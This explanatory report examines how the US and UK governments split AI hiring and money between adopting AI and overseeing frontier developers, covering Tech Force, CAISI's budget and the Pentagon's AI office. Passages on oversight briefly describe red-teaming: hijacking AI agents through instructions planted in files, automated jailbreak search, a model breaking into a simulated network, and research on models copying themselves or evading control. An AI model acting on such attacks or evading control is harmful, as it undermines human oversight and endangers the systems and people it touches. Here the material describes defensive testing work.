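# Government demand for AI talent: adopting AI in public services and defence versus overseeing frontier developers

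## What do governments hire AI specialists to do?

Governments employ specialists in artificial intelligence (AI) to use the technology and to oversee the companies that make it. Many governments now use AI tools in benefits offices, hospitals and armed forces. A few have also set up technical teams, mostly since 2023, to test the most capable commercial models for dangerous abilities. Recruitment drives and budget documents tend to group all these people as "AI talent", a label that covers at least three kinds of work.

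Adoption work means building, buying, installing and running AI systems for a government's own use, in public services or defence. Internal AI governance means managing the risks of those systems, such as unfair benefits decisions. Frontier oversight means testing, monitoring or regulating frontier developers on the public's behalf. Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

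The first question is how governments divide people and money between adoption and oversight. The second is whether skills carry over from one to the other, for example whether someone who has spent three years installing chatbots in a tax office could help test whether a model assists with bioweapons. If skills carry over, every adoption hire adds to a pool of people whom oversight bodies could later recruit. Otherwise, a government could have thousands of AI staff and still be unable to test a frontier model.

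Hiring totals don't show how many AI specialists governments recruit to adopt AI and how many to oversee frontier developers. The Executive Office of the President's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024) gave a single total of more than 150 hires in five months for the "AI Talent Surge", a hiring drive under President Biden. The drive had three aims: using AI in government, writing and enforcing AI policy, and supporting research. Its recruits could be data scientists, economists, civil rights lawyers or technical recruiters. Even a breakdown by aim would not have shown how many worked on frontier oversight, because the policy work covered privacy and civil rights as well as safety.

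### Three jobs, close up

Consult, a tool from Britain's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), is a representative example of adoption work. A ministry that consults the public may receive thousands of free-text replies and has to work out which arguments recur. Consult uses generative AI to identify themes and sort the replies into them. The Scottish Government gave the tool its first live trial on a consultation about regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, according to UKAuthority's *i.AI claims early success for Consult AI tool*. The consultation received over 2,000 responses to six questions. Scottish experts refined the themes and, because this was the first live trial, also reviewed the replies themselves.

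The UK government put the tool's F1 score at 0.76. This score measures how well the tool's sorting matched the experts'. It combines precision (P), the share of replies the tool placed under a theme that belong there, with recall (R), the share of replies belonging under a theme that the tool placed there. The formula is 2PR/(P + R), so a tool that does well on only one of the two still scores badly. Much of the remaining work on such a project is ordinary product work, including building the dashboard officials use to check the sorting.

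Internal governance work is quite different. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs Britain's main benefits, uses a machine-learning model to flag possible fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances, which are early payments to new claimants. An official then decides each flagged case. In DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), analysts checked whether the model flagged some groups without good reason. For each group, they calculated how often the model flagged requests and how often officials confirmed the flagged requests as fraudulent. They divided each rate by the comparison group's rate and treated a ratio below 0.80 or above 1.25 as notable. For example, if the model flagged 6% of requests from one group and 4% from the comparison group, the ratio would be 1.5.

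A high first ratio alone proves little, because fraud may be more common among those requests. The analysts therefore checked whether the two ratios moved together. They did for claimants under 35. Non-UK nationals, however, were more likely than UK nationals to have their requests flagged but no more likely to have them rejected afterwards. The model made more referrals for some older age groups, and a smaller share of those referrals were correct. The department kept using the model, partly because a human always makes the decision, and promised to retrain it. The analysts could not test for differences by race, religion or disability because too few of the flagged claimants had answered the optional equality questions.

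As part of frontier oversight, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In "capture the flag" exercises, the model had to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden item. It succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Testers also directed it to take over a simulated company network, a 32-step task that the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. The model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

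Interpreting such a result takes as much skill as producing it. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalise the model for actions that would set off an alarm. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once inside the network, but would not say whether it could attack well-defended ones. However, performance was still improving at the largest computing budget the testers allowed, so an attacker with more money might do better than the score suggests.

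All three jobs involve testing an AI system, and all three teams might advertise for experience in "evaluation". But i.AI's testers check whether a tool works, DWP's check whether it treats claimants fairly, and AISI's assess how much damage someone could do with a highly capable model.

### The vocabulary of oversight, and the bodies involved

In frontier oversight, an evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or tends to do, under stated conditions. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system or its safeguards to find weaknesses before others do. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does both. A briefing by NIST (2026) describes how CAISI staff built an imitation office suite, with thousands of realistic files, to study the hijacking of AI agents. An agent is a model that carries out tasks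 by itself, and a hijacker tries to plant instructions in the material the agent reads. CAISI also measures how much effort it takes to break a given model, using an automated attacker that searches for attacks by an evolutionary method, keeping and varying the promising ones. Frontier developers waive their terms of service in agreements with CAISI so that testers may try to get round the safeguards.

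Much of this testing concerns catastrophic risks, meaning very large-scale harms such as an AI-assisted biological attack, a large cyberattack or loss of human control over AI. Governments differ in which risks they include. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* directs the centre towards "demonstrable risks" and names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The AI Security Institute also studies cyber misuse, but its research areas include whether a model could copy itself or evade attempts to control it. A specialist in loss of control therefore has a more obvious employer in London than in Washington.

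In Britain, i.AI builds AI tools for public services within the Government Digital Service, while AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests frontier models. Both are part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. CAISI was officially renamed CAISSI in 2026, but the older abbreviation is more familiar. The General Services Administration (GSA) runs much of the US government's shared purchasing and technology. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) is its human resources agency, and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) works to spread AI through the armed forces. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the AI Act and promotes the use of AI in Europe.

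An organisation's name is only a rough guide to the work its staff do. An in-house programme at NIST does adoption work by supplying the institute's own researchers with AI tools, and governance work by writing internal guidance and reviewing suppliers' licences. CAISI, also at NIST, tests frontier models, but in March the first item on its list of focus areas was the spread of AI through the American economy, and it was planning roundtables on barriers to adoption in healthcare, finance and education. Helping a private hospital adopt AI is not adoption work in the sense above, because the government is not the user, and it is not oversight either. Counting every CAISI employee as an overseer would therefore overstate the American oversight effort.

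A single job can also involve both adopting AI and governing its use within government. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, Kupor (2026) warned agencies that they may be losing efficiency and quality by failing to use AI in recruitment. MeriTalk reported that the memo also sorts uses of AI into lower and higher risk, with controls to match. A personnel officer who carries out the memo does both kinds of work.

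### Why the head counts disagree

Job titles are a poor guide to what governments hire AI specialists to do, at least in the United States. OPM's *Job Titling Guidance in Alignment with Executive Order 14170* gives the example of a post that an agency advertises as "Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Engineer" but records in its personnel files as "IT Specialist". Researchers who count personnel records instead of advertisements will miss that post, because the records group it with network and helpdesk staff. The official title also confuses applicants. In GovCIO Media's *Federal AI Chiefs Laud Hiring Authorities in Search for AI Talent*, Michael Boyce, director of the AI Corps at the Department of Homeland Security, said that many AI experts do not know what an IT specialist is.

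Congress tried to fix this in 2020 with the AI in Government Act, which required OPM to create or update an occupational series (the official category for a line of work) to cover AI, and to estimate the number of AI employees, according to *The Artificial Intelligence Classification Policy and Talent Acquisition Guidance* (Hinton, 2024). But when OPM opened a faster hiring route for AI jobs under the Biden order, it spread them across six existing series, from computer scientist to management and program analyst. The categories may soon change again, because OPM has begun a review that will eventually cover more than 600 series, according to Federal News Network's *OPM launches first cycle of governmentwide job series review* (2026).

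Keyword searches have become even less reliable. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a 29 September order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The State Department extended the change to official titles but not to historical records (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026, *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications*). Both terms were still in use on federal websites in December (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). A search of federal vacancies for "AI" could therefore show a drop in late 2026 that has nothing to do with hiring.

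The number of AI specialists a government hires depends on who counts as one. The Executive Office of the President used the phrase "AI and AI-enabling" roles. Two GSA fellowship programmes expected to hire 114 technologists in 2024, of whom 35 were AI-specific and 51 AI-enabling, so their expected AI intake was 35 or 86, depending on whether AI-enabling roles are included. *Government AI Hire, Use, Buy (HUB) Roundtable Series* (Hague, Oxenstierna and Oschinski, 2025) summarises a closed discussion in which participants wanted the definition to cover program managers, strategists and policy analysts as well. Some also complained that agencies hire people to "do AI" and then steer them towards general IT work, so even a correct title can mislead. One participant guessed that 20% of the government's AI talent goes unidentified, a figure useful mainly as a sign that no one present had a better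 one.

The Pentagon has the same problem on a larger scale. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, concluded in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which posts needed AI skills. The auditors wanted the CDAO to assign responsibility for identifying them and set a timetable. In August 2024 the department said it planned to label AI roles in its personnel systems by September 2026 but needed more money to finish. It had given no further update by September 2025, and the recommendations remained open. Because the department has put billions of dollars into AI, this leaves a large gap in any count of the American government's AI workforce.

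British figures are clearer but still not directly comparable. The AI Security Institute advertises "100+ technical staff" and mentions its policy, operations and strategy teams separately. The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence's figure of about 60 covers its whole staff, including designers, delivery managers and civil service strategists.

Official headcounts can miss people who do government AI work or list them under the wrong agency. If a department buys a finished system, the supplier's engineers may do most of the adoption work while the official count shows only a contract manager. GSA's Presidential Innovation Fellows, who work inside other agencies, and staff on loan from one public body to another may be counted twice or not at all. CAISI chairs a taskforce on national security testing that draws experts from the departments of energy and homeland security and the National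 Security Agency, among others, so CAISI's headcount leaves out people it depends on. The evaluations it leads are unclassified, and any classified testing falls to agencies that seldom publish staff numbers.

Counts of government AI specialists probably miss more people working on adoption than on oversight. Oversight sits mostly in a few specialist units with public profiles, while adoption is spread across the civil service, contractors and the armed forces.

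### How the denominator can reverse the answer

Suppose a country has an oversight institute with 100 technical staff and 20 others, and an adoption unit with 50 technical staff and 80 others, mainly designers, trainers and delivery managers. Its ministries and army employ another 850 technical AI staff, none of whom works on frontier oversight. The institute then employs two thirds of the technical staff in the two units, but only 10% of the government's 1,000 technical AI staff.

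| What the analyst counts | Oversight staff | Total | Oversight share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff in the two specialist units | 100 | 150 | 67% |
| All staff in the two specialist units | 120 | 250 | 48% |
| Technical AI staff across the whole government | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |

Every row is accurate. A minister who wanted to look serious about safety would quote the top one, and a critic the bottom one.

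If the government then hires 150 more technical staff, 50 for oversight and 100 for adoption, two thirds of the new posts go to adoption. Yet oversight's share of all technical AI staff rises from 10% to 13%, because it started with so few people. Most hiring can therefore go to adoption even as the balance shifts towards oversight.

The whole-government row is the right one for seeing where specialists go, but it is also the hardest to fill in with real numbers. None of the rows can show whether oversight has enough people, because that depends on how many models the institute has to test and how hard they are to test. The institute's 100 technical staff face the same workload however many engineers the tax office employs.

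## How many AI specialists is the US government hiring to use AI?

In 2024 the US government advertised 318 technical jobs that mentioned AI, up from none in 2016. It has advertised far fewer since President Trump returned to office in January 2025. These counts come from *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) by Brookings, a Washington think tank. The report draws on federal job listings since 2016, agencies' inventories of their AI systems, memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget, and interviews with current and former technologists at eight agencies.

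Since 2016, the US government has posted more than 56,000 technical job listings, of which just over 1,600, or slightly under 3%, explicitly mention AI. The yearly number of AI listings reached 184 in 2021 and 318 in 2024, when they made up about 8% of all technical listings. Between the start of 2025 and the study's publication in April 2026, agencies posted 160 listings for full-time jobs that require AI expertise. That is roughly 130 a year, or about 40% of the 2024 figure, though the comparison is loose because the 160 includes only full-time jobs. Federal hiring of every kind also fell in this period, so the drop does not show that agencies had lost interest in AI.

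Job listings are an imperfect measure of hires because one listing can fill several posts or none. Brookings found that some recent listings meant to speed up AI adoption mention neither AI nor technology, so part of the drop may reflect a change in wording. The counts also do not separate adoption roles from oversight roles.

### Agencies use more AI while advertising fewer AI jobs

Federal agencies publish inventories of their AI "use cases", the specific tasks they use AI for. In 2023, 21 agencies reported 710. In 2025, 41 agencies reported more than 3,600, up 69% from a year earlier.

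Some of the growth probably reflects clearer reporting instructions from OMB. The entries also vary greatly in importance. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, 166 entries support health and medical services, and at the Justice Department 170 support law enforcement. But some agencies listed R and Stata, which are ordinary statistical programming tools, and a few listed the same tool several times. The number of entries grew fivefold, but AI use may not have grown as much. The inventories also leave out the Defense Department, some intelligence agencies and anything installed by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting initiative that Trump launched in early 2025.

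Most AI use is in big departments. Agencies with more than 15,000 employees reported an average of 211 uses each in 2025, compared with 48 at midsize agencies and five at those with under 1,000 staff. An agency with five uses is unlikely to employ a machine-learning team and will probably rely on suppliers or another part of government.

Dependence on suppliers helps explain how AI use could grow so quickly while AI job listings fell. More than half of the 2025 entries do not identify who developed the system. Contractors developed about 63% of the roughly 1,600 systems with an identified developer, either alone or with agency staff. That share was 72% for systems already in full use, while systems not yet deployed were split roughly evenly between contracting and in-house work.

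Brookings offers two explanations for this difference. Agencies may have become more capable, so that their newer projects depend less on suppliers. Or they may be able to build a prototype but need a contractor to turn it into a working service. Agencies will need more engineers of their own as today's pilots mature if the first explanation is right, but will hand many of those pilots to companies if the second is. Which one is right matters a lot for hiring, because nearly 60% of the uses whose stage is known are still at the pilot stage or earlier. The inventories don't show which is right, because they only allow a comparison of different systems at one moment, and many entries lack an identifying number that would let a researcher follow a single system from pilot to deployment.

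Agencies that rely on contractors still need their own specialists to judge whether a product works, negotiate its terms and notice when it fails. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) recommended that agencies collect lessons from their AI purchases and apply them to later ones.

Agencies also need people to govern their own use of AI, and the inventories give some cause for concern about that work. OMB has agencies label a use "high-impact" if the system's output is the principal basis for an outcome. Agencies gave that label to 445 uses in 2025, about 12% of the total. For each one, they are supposed to provide information about testing before deployment, impact assessments, monitoring and appeals. More than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lack some of that information, so outsiders can't tell whether agencies skipped those steps or just didn't report them.

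The Biden administration's definition was broader and covered systems that "control or significantly influence" outcomes. Brookings matched about 1,000 entries across the two years to see what the narrower definition changed. Of the entries that had the earlier label, 85% kept an equivalent one and 32 lost it, including nine that the Justice Department uses for law enforcement. Eight entries gained the label for the first time. The new definition has therefore relieved agencies of some, but not most, of their governance work.

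### The AI Talent Surge and the 2025 cuts

The rise in AI listings in 2024 was due in large part to the AI Talent Surge, which President Biden began with an executive order on 30 October 2023. The surge is usually credited with about 250 hires. Brookings reports that the task force in charge expected to hire that many by summer 2024, while *US Tech Force*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, reports that they had been hired by October 2024. The later figure may simply repeat the forecast, so 250 should be treated as approximate. The task force planned to hire 500 more people between September 2024 and September 2025.

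Agencies wanted recruits to build, train and test AI models, manage AI projects, teach other officials to work with AI, study its effects on society and advise on the legal consequences of misuse. Most of these tasks involve adopting AI or governing its use within government, though testing models could include some oversight of frontier developers.

Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, eight months before the second round of hiring was due to end. The new administration then began shrinking the federal workforce. Recent recruits were especially vulnerable because managers can dismiss federal employees more easily during their probationary period, which lasts up to three years at some agencies. Many of the AI specialists had been in their jobs for less than a year, so an agency that needed to cut staff quickly could lose the people it had worked hardest to recruit, regardless of their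 skills.

The US Digital Service, a White House technology team that became the US DOGE Service, lost staff. The administration also closed 18F, a team at the General Services Administration that built software for other agencies. Brookings could not determine how many of the surge's recruits left in this period, and the number still in government could be well below 250.

### How Tech Force hires

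In December 2025 the administration began its own recruitment drive, Tech Force. OPM presented it as a way to bring engineers, data scientists and technology managers into government to modernise its systems, and named 29 companies as partners. The goal was about 1,000 recruits a year. For comparison, the US Digital Corps, an older GSA fellowship for people early in their careers, took 70 in its 2024 intake.

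Tech Force uses pooled hiring. Normally an agency writes its own advertisement, sorts the applications and assesses the candidates, which takes about 100 days. Under Tech Force, OPM advertises on agencies' behalf, collects the applications, runs a technical assessment and offers the successful candidates to agencies. Each agency chooses whom to interview and hire, arranges any security clearance, assigns the work and pays the salary from its own budget. The recruits join under Schedule A, an authority that lets agencies skip the formal rating and ranking that ordinary hiring requires.

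The number of Tech Force recruits does not show how many AI specialists the government is hiring. OPM's *Mission Engineer*, a job advertisement open until 22 December 2026, describes Tech Force as a source of "top AI and engineering talent", but none of the duties it lists mentions AI. They include simulating missiles, aircraft and undersea warfare in C++, and helping senior officials choose which weapons research to fund. The advertisement offers "many vacancies" in Washington, and the Pentagon and other agencies may hire from it. Appointments last two years, may be extended to four, and require a top-secret clearance.

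Pooling shortens the search for candidates but does little to speed up the steps that follow. Before the first recruits arrived, LawAI identified several likely delays. A security clearance typically takes two to six months, and sometimes longer. Agencies had received no dedicated money for the programme, so each would have to pay salaries from its existing budget. Several agencies might also pursue the same candidate while overlooking others.

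The Presidential Management Fellows programme, an older scheme, gave grounds for this caution. OPM selected finalists from many disciplines and left agencies to hire them. In the ten years before the government ended the programme in 2025, about half of the finalists never got a federal job. Agencies had to pay OPM $8,000 for each finalist they hired, which discouraged some agencies, and slow decisions gave candidates time to find other work.

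Tech Force has grown more slowly than planned. OPM began offering candidates to agencies around April 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). By May, agencies had hired about 200 people, but only 10 had started work. About 60 had started by June. On 17 November, OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said "just about 500" were at work, half the goal for the first cohort, which OPM had originally wanted in place by September.

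In May, 190 of the 200 people agencies had chosen were still waiting, so a shortage of suitable applicants could not explain the delay. Dawn Zimmer, chief information officer at the Department of Energy, blamed lengthy onboarding. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's security approval scheme for cloud services, wrote that the preference given to military veterans had made hiring difficult. His agency then temporarily placed him on leave. An OPM spokesperson told FedScoop that agencies were eager for the recruits and that the programme would reach its goal.

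If the programme recruits 1,000 people a year and everyone leaves after two years, it would level off at 2,000 people. At the first year's pace of about 500 recruits, it would level off at 1,000. In remarks OPM published, Kupor said he expects many recruits to move to private companies when their terms end. LawAI proposed letting people who complete the programme apply for permanent federal jobs without competing against the general public, so that agencies could keep those who want to stay.

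In August 2026, OPM told agencies to put technology recruiting at the centre of their staffing plans and set a government-wide goal that at least 33% of external hires be early in their careers, according to Newhouse (2026), in *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*. Only about 7% of federal employees are under 30. But the 33% goal covers all external hires, so agencies could meet it by hiring junior staff in other fields, such as accounting and nursing.

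Older routes into government are still open, on a smaller scale. The Digital Corps graduated its largest class in July 2026 (Robles, 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*). This is a success for the government but also a staffing problem, because graduates who don't find another federal post will leave.

### Has Tech Force sent anyone to test frontier models?

There is no public sign that CAISI has received staff through the programme, although it could have. The Commerce Department, which contains CAISI, was on OPM's list of participating departments at the launch. But the list also included Agriculture, Housing, Transportation and more than a dozen other bodies, and Commerce has many other systems to modernise. Kupor gave no breakdown by agency for his figure of 500.

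The programme's stated purpose strongly suggests a focus on adopting AI. Its listed projects are AI implementation, application development, data modernisation and digital service delivery. LawAI noticed that the list omitted evaluating and monitoring AI models, and argued for adding this work, partly because it might attract stronger applicants. Engineers can rarely test models for national security risks outside government. Even if CAISI had received 25 of the 500 recruits, that would be only 5%.

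Moving into oversight would also create a conflict of interest for some recruits. Tech Force's partners include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, and the programme draws many of its managers from partner companies. These managers must resign or take unpaid leave while they serve, but may be able to keep company shares they have yet to receive. Federal rules bar employees from official actions that would unduly benefit them financially. A manager with OpenAI shares could therefore hardly help decide whether OpenAI's latest model is dangerous, though they could help the Department of Agriculture replace an old database with little difficulty.

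Spending from the Technology Modernization Fund, which GSA and OMB run to improve agencies' technology, is easier to divide between adoption and oversight. After a 2024 call for AI proposals, the fund supported $51 million of projects. The State Department received $18.2 million to use generative AI in diplomacy, and the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, received $10 million. Oversight therefore got about a fifth of the money. The sum is small, and one round of grants is weak evidence about federal spending as a whole, but it shows that a fund meant for modernisation can also pay for oversight.

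### What GSA does for other agencies

GSA does some of the work centrally, so each agency needs fewer specialists. On its own, a small agency that wanted a chatbot to help its staff draft letters would have to negotiate with a supplier, check the product's security, set it up and train people to use it.

The first job is agreeing a price, which GSA does for the whole government under a strategy called OneGov, so that agencies don't each negotiate the same contract. FedRAMP, the approval scheme that Waterman directs, then reviews the security of cloud services before agencies use them. It was designed for software that changes little after approval, so it suits AI products badly, and GSA is introducing a faster version called FedRAMP 20x. An agency may still have to do its own security assessment before switching a product on.

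GSA runs USAi, a shared platform where agencies can try AI models before deciding whether to build or buy systems around them. It also offers AI training, but Brookings found that federal employees have little incentive to take time away from their other duties for it.

GSA can send technologists to agencies that need people more than products. The 2026 class of Presidential Innovation Fellows has 17 members, who will spend a year at ten agencies. Their projects include building AI tools to speed up infrastructure permits and preparing Department of Veterans Affairs staff to work with AI. GSA has also recently hired engineers for USAi, but didn't say how many when it announced the fellows.

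NIST, which houses CAISI, is one of the ten host agencies. If every host has at least one fellow, NIST can have at most eight. GSA did not name the unit within NIST that will receive them, so a fellow there could be working on either AI adoption or oversight of frontier developers.

Central services let agencies use more AI without a matching rise in hiring. One negotiator at GSA can act for dozens of agencies that would otherwise hire their own, and one approved product can serve thousands of officials. This helps small agencies, but it makes the number of AI specialists a weaker measure of how much AI the government uses. It could also leave an agency with a tool that nobody on its staff understands well enough to question.

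### The Pentagon's AI office

The civilian inventories leave out defence. The Defense Department counted 378 AI uses of its own in February 2026, according to GAO. The CDAO provides strategy, policy, training and shared systems, but the army, navy and other parts of the department do much of the work themselves, so CDAO staff are only a fraction of the people working on AI in defence.

The office lost many of those staff in 2025. Some left through the administration's workforce reductions and others chose to go. One official told DefenseScoop that the organisation was "clearly in crisis". DefenseScoop also reported that, according to fiscal 2026 budget documents, the office's chief technology officer post "no longer exists or manages resources".

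Defense One's *Pentagon reductions set back critical AI-data platform* (2025) examined how staff cuts affected Advana, a system that combines the Pentagon's data on spending, supplies and readiness. Advana had more than 72,000 users by 2023 and was central to the department's AI plans. The office lost two leading architects and supporting staff. These losses amounted to nearly 60% of workers, but it is unclear whether that share refers to the entire office or only the Advana team. One official said the number of contracted staff had also fallen by 80%.

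The loss of a fairly small team did so much damage because the work requires knowledge that is hard to replace, including where the data are and what they mean. The Pentagon must also check software, hardware and data against its own security standards, and adding one source of data can take months. Promised upgrades fell behind schedule, and some commands began keeping data to themselves again. The department disputed this account and called claims of dysfunction unfounded. A person familiar with the contracts attributed the fall in contractor numbers to normal transitions.

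In August 2025 the department moved the CDAO down a level, from reporting directly to the deputy secretary of defense to reporting to the under secretary for research and engineering. The memo ordering the change presented it as a way to drive AI adoption, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). One former senior official feared that projects nearly ready for use would turn into a "science project" under a research chief.

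Andrew Mapes, the office's deputy head, disagreed in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), saying that the office no longer had to run its own business office and could concentrate on delivering AI. The defence secretary's January 2026 strategy had given it seven projects, all of which, as Mapes described them, involve using AI. The first to launch, GenAI.mil, offers generative AI tools to the department's personnel. Others put AI agents into command systems, speed up simulation and testing, or automate office work.

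On 13 November 2026 the department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, with a mission that includes giving troops AI tools "at speed and scale", according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). (Trump gave the Defense Department the title "Department of War" in 2025, although only Congress can formally change the name.) Existing programmes and contracts continued unchanged.

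It is hard to tell whether the office has replaced the people it lost. Vincent (2026) found in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office's new website names only Mapes and the office's head, Cameron Stanley. An anonymous source said that several other senior roles were empty. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who directs the Maven Smart System, the department's main AI platform for command and intelligence, or say how the office is now organised.

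Vacancies are easier to document on the governance side. The office's Responsible AI staff check that the department's own systems are safe, lawful and reliable. Only three of the team's 10 authorised posts were filled as of February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The "oversight" in that title refers to internal AI governance.

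Three people could not examine 378 AI uses in any depth by themselves, and each part of the department is supposed to appoint its own lead for responsible AI. But the central team provides guidance and tools for all of these leads, and GAO recommended that the CDAO address its workforce needs. The team's task is also changing. The January strategy defines responsible AI partly as using models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, so the term now covers a demand on suppliers as well as a safeguard.

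### War Force

In June 2026 the Pentagon and OPM opened a defence branch of Tech Force called War Force. OPM's *War Force to Recruit Top Engineers to Enhance American Military Technological Dominance* describes the job as deploying and integrating technologies such as frontier AI, machine learning, automation and data systems. This is adoption work, even when it involves a frontier model. The recruits, known as forward-deployed engineers, work inside military units and adapt software to each unit's needs. For instance, a unit might have a capable model and plenty of data but nobody who can connect the two on a secure network.

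OPM said the campaign aimed to attract "hundreds" of qualified applicants, which is an easier goal than hundreds of hires. *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ campaign in push for software engineers* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Pentagon planned to begin interviews in late July. Because War Force is part of Tech Force, any of its recruits who had started by November are probably among Kupor's 500, so adding the two programmes' totals would count them twice.

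The department the new engineers are joining lost nearly 11% of its civilian workforce between December 2024 and January 2026, falling from 778,188 people to 695,248. It lost 24,366 technical employees by the end of fiscal 2025 and another 2,787 in the following three months. OPM defines technical jobs broadly, so most of these employees were probably not software specialists. But about 7,600 reportedly worked in information technology, roughly 15 times the number of people who had started work through Tech Force by November.

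The Pentagon's loss of 7,600 people overstates its loss of AI talent, because many of them probably maintained networks or answered support calls. A few strong engineers might contribute more to an AI project than a much larger support team. But as the Advana case shows, new engineers depend on colleagues who know the department's data and rules, and two years is a short time to learn them.

### Paying for staff, contractors and weapons

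Defence AI budgets can pay for public employees, contractors or weapons, and only spending on public employees adds directly to the government's own expertise. A large budget therefore need not mean many government specialists. The table compares a rough wage bill for Tech Force with two contracts connected to Advana.

| Item | What the money buys | Total | Yearly average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 engineers at War Force's starting salary | Government staff | – | About $63 million |
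| Booz Allen Hamilton's contract to expand and maintain Advana | Contractor services | $674 million over five years | About $135 million |
| Planned contract for Advana and other AI work, put on hold in July 2025 | Services from several contractors | Up to $15 billion over ten years | Up to $1.5 billion |

The first row is an illustration that applies a salary of $125,776 to everyone in Tech Force and leaves out pensions, equipment and recruitment costs. Even so, one company's contract for a single data platform was worth about twice as much per year as the wages of 500 engineers. The $15 billion is the most the Pentagon could have ordered, and it had not committed to spending that much.

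The government also pays for staff through contracts. If half the money in Booz Allen's contract went on labour, at $250,000 per person a year including overheads, it would support about 270 workers. Federal headcounts would not include these workers, but they would still come from the national supply of technical staff.

Spending on weapons is much less closely tied to hiring. Much of an autonomous drone's price covers the airframe, sensors and other hardware, and once the design works, the Pentagon can buy another thousand without recruiting another AI specialist. A budget total that combines drones with AI software is therefore a poor guide to how many AI specialists the department employs.

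The total pay of the Pentagon's existing AI staff is even harder to estimate, because the department has not fully identified who they are.

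## How large is the US effort to test frontier models?

Congress gives CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, $10 million a year. With some extra money in 2026, that is probably enough for 20 to 35 people, though the government doesn't publish the centre's headcount. Other agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), also help with testing and disclose even less about their staff. By comparison, Tech Force alone had about 500 people at work in November 2026.

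### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration set up the centre in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Leading AI companies agreed to share details of their models with it and to follow government guidelines on testing, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story. They agreed voluntarily, and the centre still depends on their consent.

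In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. FedScoop saw the removal of "safety" from the name as a sign that the administration wanted faster development, but judged that the centre's main role had hardly changed. Its emphasis shifted somewhat towards national security risks and foreign AI.

The centre's workload grew in July 2025, when President Trump's AI Action Plan gave it 17 tasks, according to NIST's recruitment page, *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. They include security research, national security evaluations, analysis of foreign competitors and voluntary standards. The plan recommends these tasks but does not legally require them, so the centre can leave some undone if it lacks the staff.

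The second renaming, to CAISSI, followed Trump's "super intelligence" order of September 2026. The centre's published mandate still rests on voluntary agreements with developers. Congress has not yet established the centre in law, so a commerce secretary can reshape it more easily.

### The budget, and what Congress has done with it

Congress gave CAISI $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. NIST's total for AI research and measurement, including CAISI's share, was $55 million, according to a letter from House members published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026).

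The centre also has the $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, counts half of it in each year, putting CAISI's 2026 funding at $15 million. The real split may differ. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* records a $4.3 million transfer from GSA for "IT modernization" in 2025 and none for 2026. GSA helps run the fund, so this could be part of the loan, but NIST does not name the fund. The loan covers only those two years, so it is a poor basis for hiring permanent staff.

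For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the administration asked for $27 million for CAISI, made up of a base of $11 million and an increase of about $16 million. AI was the only area in which NIST proposed a program increase, in a budget that would have cut the agency's total funding by more than half, partly by dropping one-off projects that Congress had added. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the CAISI figure as $28 million, apparently because it includes an inflation adjustment that the budget submission applies to all of NIST's AI work.

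According to the latest public accounts, Congress had not clearly accepted or rejected the increase. The House Appropriations Committee approved its spending bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May, according to AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026). The bill provides $725 million for NIST's research, which the committee's Democrats calculated was $119 million less than in 2026. That is about $4 million below the administration's request, so the House could fund CAISI's increase if it accepted most of the proposed cuts to other research. But the total does not show CAISI's share. In November, more than a month into the new fiscal year, the Associated Press still gave the centre's allocation as $10 million a year.

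A separate bill, sponsored by the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, would establish CAISI in law and authorise $20 million a year, though Congress would still have to provide the money in an appropriations bill. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June. Obernolte had proposed an amendment raising the figure to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, would have supported the increase.

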